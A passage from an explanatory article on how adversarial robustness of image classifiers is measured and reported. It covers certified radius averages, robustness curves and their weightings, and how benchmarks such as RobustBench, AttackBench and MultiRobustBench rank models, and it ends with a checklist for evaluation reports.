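The result was the highest average certified radius on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels they tested. These are their certified accuracies for σ = 0.5, next to training with noise alone and CAT-RS, the best earlier method by this measure:

| Training method | Average radius | Clean accuracy | At 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 |
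|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise alone | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

Their method has the best average but the lowest clean accuracy, nine points below training with noise alone. CAT-RS has a milder version of the same tradeoff. Sun and colleagues found that all the leading methods they examined improve accuracy at large radii while reducing it at small ones. On ImageNet, their recipe recovered between 85% and 97% of the best earlier methods' improvement over training with noise alone.

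Sun and colleagues also reviewed 13 papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten adapted the model and claimed the best results to date, and seven of those ten based the claim on the average radius without improving certified accuracy at every radius. The gains at large radii are real, as Sun and colleagues accept, but a reader who saw only the average would not know that the methods had lost accuracy at small radii.

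Adding more noise can also raise the average. For Consistency, one of the methods in the comparison, raising σ from 0.25 to 1 increases the average radius from 0.547 to 0.757 but lowers clean accuracy from 75.8% to 45.7%. The critique seems to have drawn no direct reply, and researchers still report the measure. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) uses a mean certified radius for a network that estimates people's ages, and finds that more noise increases the radius but makes the estimates worse. It plots the radius against the error to show this trade-off.

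Sun and colleagues suggest two replacements. The first is the distribution of p over the test images, measured with many noisy copies of each. Because R depends only on p when σ is fixed, this distribution is the certified accuracy curve with a transformed axis, so they are in effect recommending the curve. The second is the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels. This suits a comparison of training methods, but it combines results from several networks, so a buyer who needs a single network can't get all of those accuracies.

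### Weights are a choice of budgets

Measuring the area only up to a maximum budget E limits the influence of very large distances. The width of each image's rectangle is then its distance or E, whichever is smaller, so the truncated area is the mean of these capped distances. Dividing that area by E gives the average robust accuracy over budgets from 0 to E.

With the cap, an attack that searches only up to E is enough to compute the truncated area, because an image on which it fails counts as exactly E. The cap also gives the program that always answers "cat" a score of only 10%, instead of an unlimited area.

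Capping large distances is safer than dropping them. Bastani and colleagues defined "adversarial severity", which Kielhöfer and colleagues describe as the mean of only those distances below a chosen limit. With a limit of 8, model A has six correctly classified images below the limit, and their mean distance is 4.5. If the image at distance 7 improved to 20, it would drop out of the calculation and the mean would fall to 4.0, even though the model had become more robust. The capped mean over all ten images would correctly rise, from 5.1 to 5.2. Severity can therefore be interpreted only alongside the share of images below the limit.

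A truncated area still counts every budget up to E equally. An evaluator who cares more about some budgets can give each one a weight w(ε), with the weights adding up to 1, and compute

weighted area = ∫ w(ε) ρ(ε) dε

The weighted area is the probability that the classifier gets a random test image right under attack, when the attacker's budget is drawn at random according to w, independently of the image. Equal weights up to E give the truncated area divided by E. Putting all the weight on 8/255 gives robust accuracy at 8/255, so the usual leaderboard score is also a weighted area.

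If one model's curve is never below another's, no choice of weights can reverse their order. If the curves cross, some weights favour each model, because the evaluator can always put most of the weight where the preferred one leads. Models A and B show how easily this happens:

| Budgets that count (in units of 1/255) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4, equally | 82.5% | 60% |
| 0 to 10, equally | 54% | 44% |
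| 6 to 9, equally | 30% | 33.3% |
| 7 only | 30% | 40% |

The ranking of the smoothed classifiers depends on how their curves are reduced to one number. Joining their certified accuracies with straight lines and averaging from radius 0 to 0.5, the ℓ2 reference budget for CIFAR-10, puts training with noise alone first at 57.4%, CAT-RS second at 56.6% and the method of Sun and colleagues last at 54.6%. At exactly 0.5, CAT-RS is first and noise alone is last. The average over all radii puts the method of Sun and colleagues first, and about 64% of its score comes from radii beyond 0.5.

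Adversarial training under ℓ∞ has the same problem. In Teymourian and colleagues' results, PGD-10 averages 58.6% between 3/255 and 9/255, compared with 57.4% for TRADES. If the range extends to 17/255, TRADES is ahead, 43.3% to 42.8%.

The scale of the axis also affects how much each perturbation budget contributes to the area under the curve. On a logarithmic axis, the step from 1/255 to 2/255 is as wide as the step from 8/255 to 16/255, so small budgets count far more than they would on a linear axis.

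An evaluator who needs one number should choose the range of perturbation budgets and their weights based on the expected attacks, before seeing the curves. Equal weights up to a stated limit are a reasonable default when little is known about the attacker. If a modest change in the limit reverses the order of two models, one number is not enough to rank them.

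## What papers and benchmarks report

Researchers have recommended publishing the whole robustness curve since at least 2018. Two years later, most of the papers in a small survey still tested only one perturbation budget. The best-known leaderboard still ranks models at one budget per norm.

### Where the advice came from

Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli recommended robustness curves, which they called security evaluation curves, in *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 survey of attacks on machine learning. Cinà et al. and Scionis et al. both cite the survey for the idea. This is partly self-citation, since Biggio and Roli co-authored both papers.

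In 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* included the curve in its checklist for avoiding common severe flaws, along with stating what the attacker can do and reporting clean accuracy. A mistake on any of these items can invalidate a paper's claims. But the paper recommends the curve mostly as a test of the attack, and includes little about using it to compare models.

Göpfert and colleagues defined the robustness curve in the same year, and Dong and colleagues strongly advised researchers to use such curves as their main measure. In 2020, Risse and colleagues proposed the curve as the standard tool for comparing classifiers and released software to compute it.

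### A count of 22 papers

Risse and colleagues also checked what researchers were actually doing. They looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS 2019, ICLR 2020 and ICML 2020:

| Budgets tested | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| One | 12 |
| A few | 5 |
| The whole range | 5 |

Three of the five papers that covered the whole range were about randomised smoothing, which gives a certified radius for every image. A fourth derived a bound on the error as a function of the budget. Only the fifth, by Maini and colleagues, measured a complete curve by experiment without relying on randomisation. (Scionis and colleagues later tested a network from this paper as C9.)

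Four of the five papers therefore had a method that produces results for every budget anyway. Only one of the other 18 covered the whole range. This suggests that the extra work of measuring a curve was a large part of why the rest did not report one.

There seems to be no newer count. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues still described testing at a single budget as the common practice. Papers that introduce attacks vary more in what they report. Cinà and colleagues complained in 2025 that some give success rates at a fixed budget and others give median distances, which makes their results hard to compare.

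### Why certified accuracy comes as a curve

In randomised smoothing, an image's certified radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the probability of the most common label, estimated from one set of noisy copies. The radius does not depend on the perturbation budget, so the evaluator can use the same estimates to calculate certified accuracy at any budget.

Suppose a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5 mislabels one of four images and labels the other three correctly, with p = 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99. The certified radii of those three are 0.26, 0.64 and 1.16. Certified accuracy is then 75% at a radius of 0.25, 50% at 0.5 and 25% at 1.0. Measuring adversarial accuracy at the same three radii with a fixed-budget attack would take three runs.

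Reporting accuracy at many radii became normal in this area, but Sun and colleagues found that many papers still based their main claim on the average radius.

RobustBench, by Croce and colleagues, doesn't include certified accuracy curves, which are lower bounds on robust accuracy. It reports only upper bounds, because certified methods often greatly underestimate robustness. It also accepts only models that always give the same output for the same input, which excludes classifiers that draw fresh noise for each prediction.

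### Two competitions and an early benchmark

According to Dong and colleagues, two public competitions used different scores: accuracy at a given budget in the NeurIPS 2017 competition, and median perturbation distance in the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge. Each score gives only one point on the robustness curve, so neither is enough to reconstruct the rest. Croce and colleagues point out that both competitions had a deadline and could rank only the defences that existed at the time.

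Dong and colleagues computed both scores for the eight CIFAR-10 models in their own benchmark, and for one pair the scores disagree. RSE, short for random self-ensemble, adds random noise inside the network and averages several predictions. Convex is the defence with provable guarantees and a clean accuracy of 66.3%. These are their results under ℓ∞ against the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD:

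| Model | Clean accuracy | Median distance | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSE | 86.1% | 0.018 | 23.5% |
| Convex | 66.3% | 0.016 | 34.3% |

RSE would rank above Convex in a competition based on the median, but below it in one based on accuracy at 8/255. The median of 0.018 is about 4.6/255, so the measured curves cross between that perturbation size and 8/255.

Dong and colleagues ran 15 attacks on 16 models and reported the results of their benchmark as two kinds of curve rather than a single ranking. The first plots accuracy against the perturbation budget. The second fixes the budget and plots accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries to the model. They found that two models can switch order along either kind of curve.

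The second curve is mainly useful for checking that the attack has converged. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* points out that an attacker who can compute 100 steps can almost always compute 1,000, so a model that takes longer to break is hardly safer. The number of queries matters more when the attacker has to send each one to someone else's server, which may limit queries or charge for them.

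### RobustBench

RobustBench gives each model's clean accuracy and its robust accuracy at the reference budget. In May 2026, the package page that Croce and colleagues maintain still listed CIFAR-10 models at the original budgets of 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2.

The robust accuracies on that page don't always come from AutoAttack alone. If another evaluation finds more errors, RobustBench also records the lower figure, which can change which model ranks first. The ℓ∞ leader in Bunzel's account, with a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%, seems to be the model that the package page ranks second with 73.10%, behind the network of Bartoldson and colleagues with 73.71%. A stronger attack would explain the drop from 75.28% to 73.10%.

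Clean accuracy and robust accuracy are two points on each curve, which is enough for the crossing check described earlier. The top three models in the RobustBench paper showed no crossing by this check. In 16 of the 45 pairs among the ten most robust ℓ∞ models on the May 2026 list, however, the model with lower robust accuracy has higher clean accuracy, so the pair's measured curves must cross below 8/255.

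In eleven of the 16 pairs, the gap in clean accuracy is at least 1.5 points, which is too large to be luck on 10,000 images. In two of those eleven, the lead at 8/255 is less certain because it is under one point. All eleven involve the model in sixth or eighth place. Both of these models combine two networks to balance accuracy and robustness, and their clean accuracies are 95.19% and 95.23%, compared with 93.68% for the leader. Someone who expects only tiny perturbations might do better with the sixth model than with the first, but the two published accuracies don't show how tiny the perturbations would have to be.

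Accuracy at other budgets is not hard to measure, because RobustBench also distributes most of the trained models. The sample code on the package page loads one of them and runs PGD with a list of budgets that contains only 8/255. Adding more budgets to the list would produce a rough robustness curve. An evaluator who wants a careful curve could run a minimum-norm attack on the same model, as Scionis and colleagues did for many of their models.

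RobustBench already tests models at five levels of severity for common corruptions, such as fog and motion blur. This separate leaderboard ranks models by their average accuracy, and Croce and colleagues also publish a file with the accuracy for each corruption and level. A similar file with the accuracy at each perturbation budget would give readers most of what they need.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the budget of 8/255 is unrealistic because AutoAttack changes images so much that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them. The score is still a valid measure of whether a harmful change exists, and an attacker who knows about the detector could look for changes that avoid it. But the finding is a good reason to report smaller budgets too, since changes that are harder to detect may matter more in practice.

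### Benchmarks with many budgets

MultiRobustBench tests CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Three types use the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, and others make changes that these norms measure poorly, such as altering an image's colours. Twenty strengths are enough for a rough curve, but the site ranks models by a single score that combines all the results. Visitors can choose to rank by average or worst-case performance.

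AttackBench uses curves to rank attacks instead of models, with the area-based score described earlier. Cinà and colleagues ran 102 attacks on nine networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This produces a curve for each attack on each network, but nine networks are too few to rank defences usefully.

AttackBench is more useful for choosing an attack. The attacks σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD did consistently well on both data sets. Cinà and colleagues also found that some library implementations crash and that others don't accept a different budget for each image. An evaluator who wants to run a binary search on many images at once should first check that the implementation accepts per-image budgets.

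*Adversarial Frontiers*, from July 2026, comes closest to a curve-based replacement for RobustBench. Scionis and colleagues plot the curves of all 30 models under all four norms and rank the models by their Defense Optimality Index. They have released their code and a fixed pool of models for later comparisons.

However, the pool does not contain the strongest models. Its best CIFAR-10 entries reach 67.8% robust accuracy at 8/255 under AutoAttack, about six points below the top of the RobustBench list. The benchmark also uses 1,000 images per data set, so its margins of error are about three times as wide as they would be on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

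The benchmarks differ most in how much of a model's curve a reader can recover:

| Benchmark | Ranks | Ranking based on | Curve available to readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Vision Challenge, 2018 | models | median distance | One point, at 50% accuracy |
| Dong and colleagues | no overall ranking | – | Plotted for 16 models |
| RobustBench | models | accuracy at one budget per norm | Two points; the rest by attacking the downloadable models |
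| MultiRobustBench | models | combined score over nine attacks and 20 strengths | Up to 20 points per attack, if the separate results are available |
| AttackBench | attacks | area between curves | Measured for nine networks |
| *Adversarial Frontiers* | models | Defense Optimality Index | Plotted for 30 models in four norms |

### Why leaderboards kept one number

Risse and colleagues believed that researchers kept using single budgets because they didn't know the drawbacks. That can't fully explain why RobustBench uses them, since its package page cites the 2019 guidelines. The benchmark's design suggests more practical reasons.

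Leaderboards rank models by a single number, which a robustness curve does not provide. Even benchmarks that measure many perturbation budgets usually reduce their results to one score. Publishing curves would not remove the need to choose a number, but it would let readers check whether the choice affects the ranking.

Three of AutoAttack's four attacks search for an error within a fixed budget. The other, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, but AutoAttack runs it only on images for which the two earlier attacks found no error. On a weak model, that excludes most images. AutoAttack therefore doesn't return a distance for each image, and drawing a robustness curve with it requires a separate run at each budget.

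Those extra runs require a lot of computation, especially because Croce and colleagues evaluate every submitted model themselves. Small budgets take the most computation because more images are still classified correctly after each attack. This makes the part of the curve below 8/255, where the 16 crossings lie, the hardest to measure this way. Minimum-norm attacks avoid these repeated runs.

Ranking models by a new measure would also mean attacking them all again, and the package page lists 76 CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞ alone. A gradual change seems more realistic. RobustBench could keep its present ranking and add a curve for each new model, then add curves for the older models when computing time is available.

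### What to include in a report

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns against following checklists blindly, because a useless defence could probably satisfy every item. A checklist can still ensure that readers have enough information to find mistakes. The examples below describe an invented evaluation on CIFAR-10.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | The norm and the scale of the pixel values | ℓ∞, with values from 0 to 1 |
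| Range | The largest budget and the reason for it | 0 to 16/255, where changes become visible |
| Attack | Every attack, with its software, steps, restarts and any cap on the distance | The 12,000-pass ensemble, plus AutoAttack at 8/255 |
| Errors | How misclassified images count | Distance zero |
| Sample | How many images, how the evaluator chose them, and the margin of error | 1,000 random test images; ± 4.3 points for the whole curve |
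| Clean accuracy | Accuracy on the same images without an attack | 92.4% |
| Distances | Where to download the result for each image | A file with 1,000 rows |

The attack needs the most detail because it can change the result more than anything else on the list. Dong and colleagues measured a median distance of 0.018 for RSE against the basic iterative method. Against NES, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs, they measured 0.293, about 16 times as much. That is nearly 75/255, far beyond the point where noise makes most images unrecognisable. RSE's random predictions had disrupted the NES attack, so a reader who saw only the larger median would greatly overestimate the model's robustness.

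An example on the RobustBench package page shows why sample size matters. On 50 images, two of AutoAttack's four attacks reduce one model's accuracy to 52%. The full evaluation gives 59.53%, even though using all four attacks should lower the accuracy. The 50 images must have been unusually hard for the model, which is quite likely with so few, since the standard error is about 7 points.

The evaluator should also release the trained model and the code. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* reports that in 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times as long rebuilding published defences as attacking them. The released model has to be the one that was evaluated, because a newly trained copy may have a different curve.

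The file of distances needs one row per image, giving its test-set number, whether the model labels it correctly without an attack, the size of the smallest change found to cause an error, and the attack that found it. If no attack succeeded, the row should give the largest budget tested and mark the distance as unknown. Even for 10,000 images, the file would usually be smaller than one photograph. Readers could then draw the curve, count errors differently or compare the model with another image by image, without running an attack.
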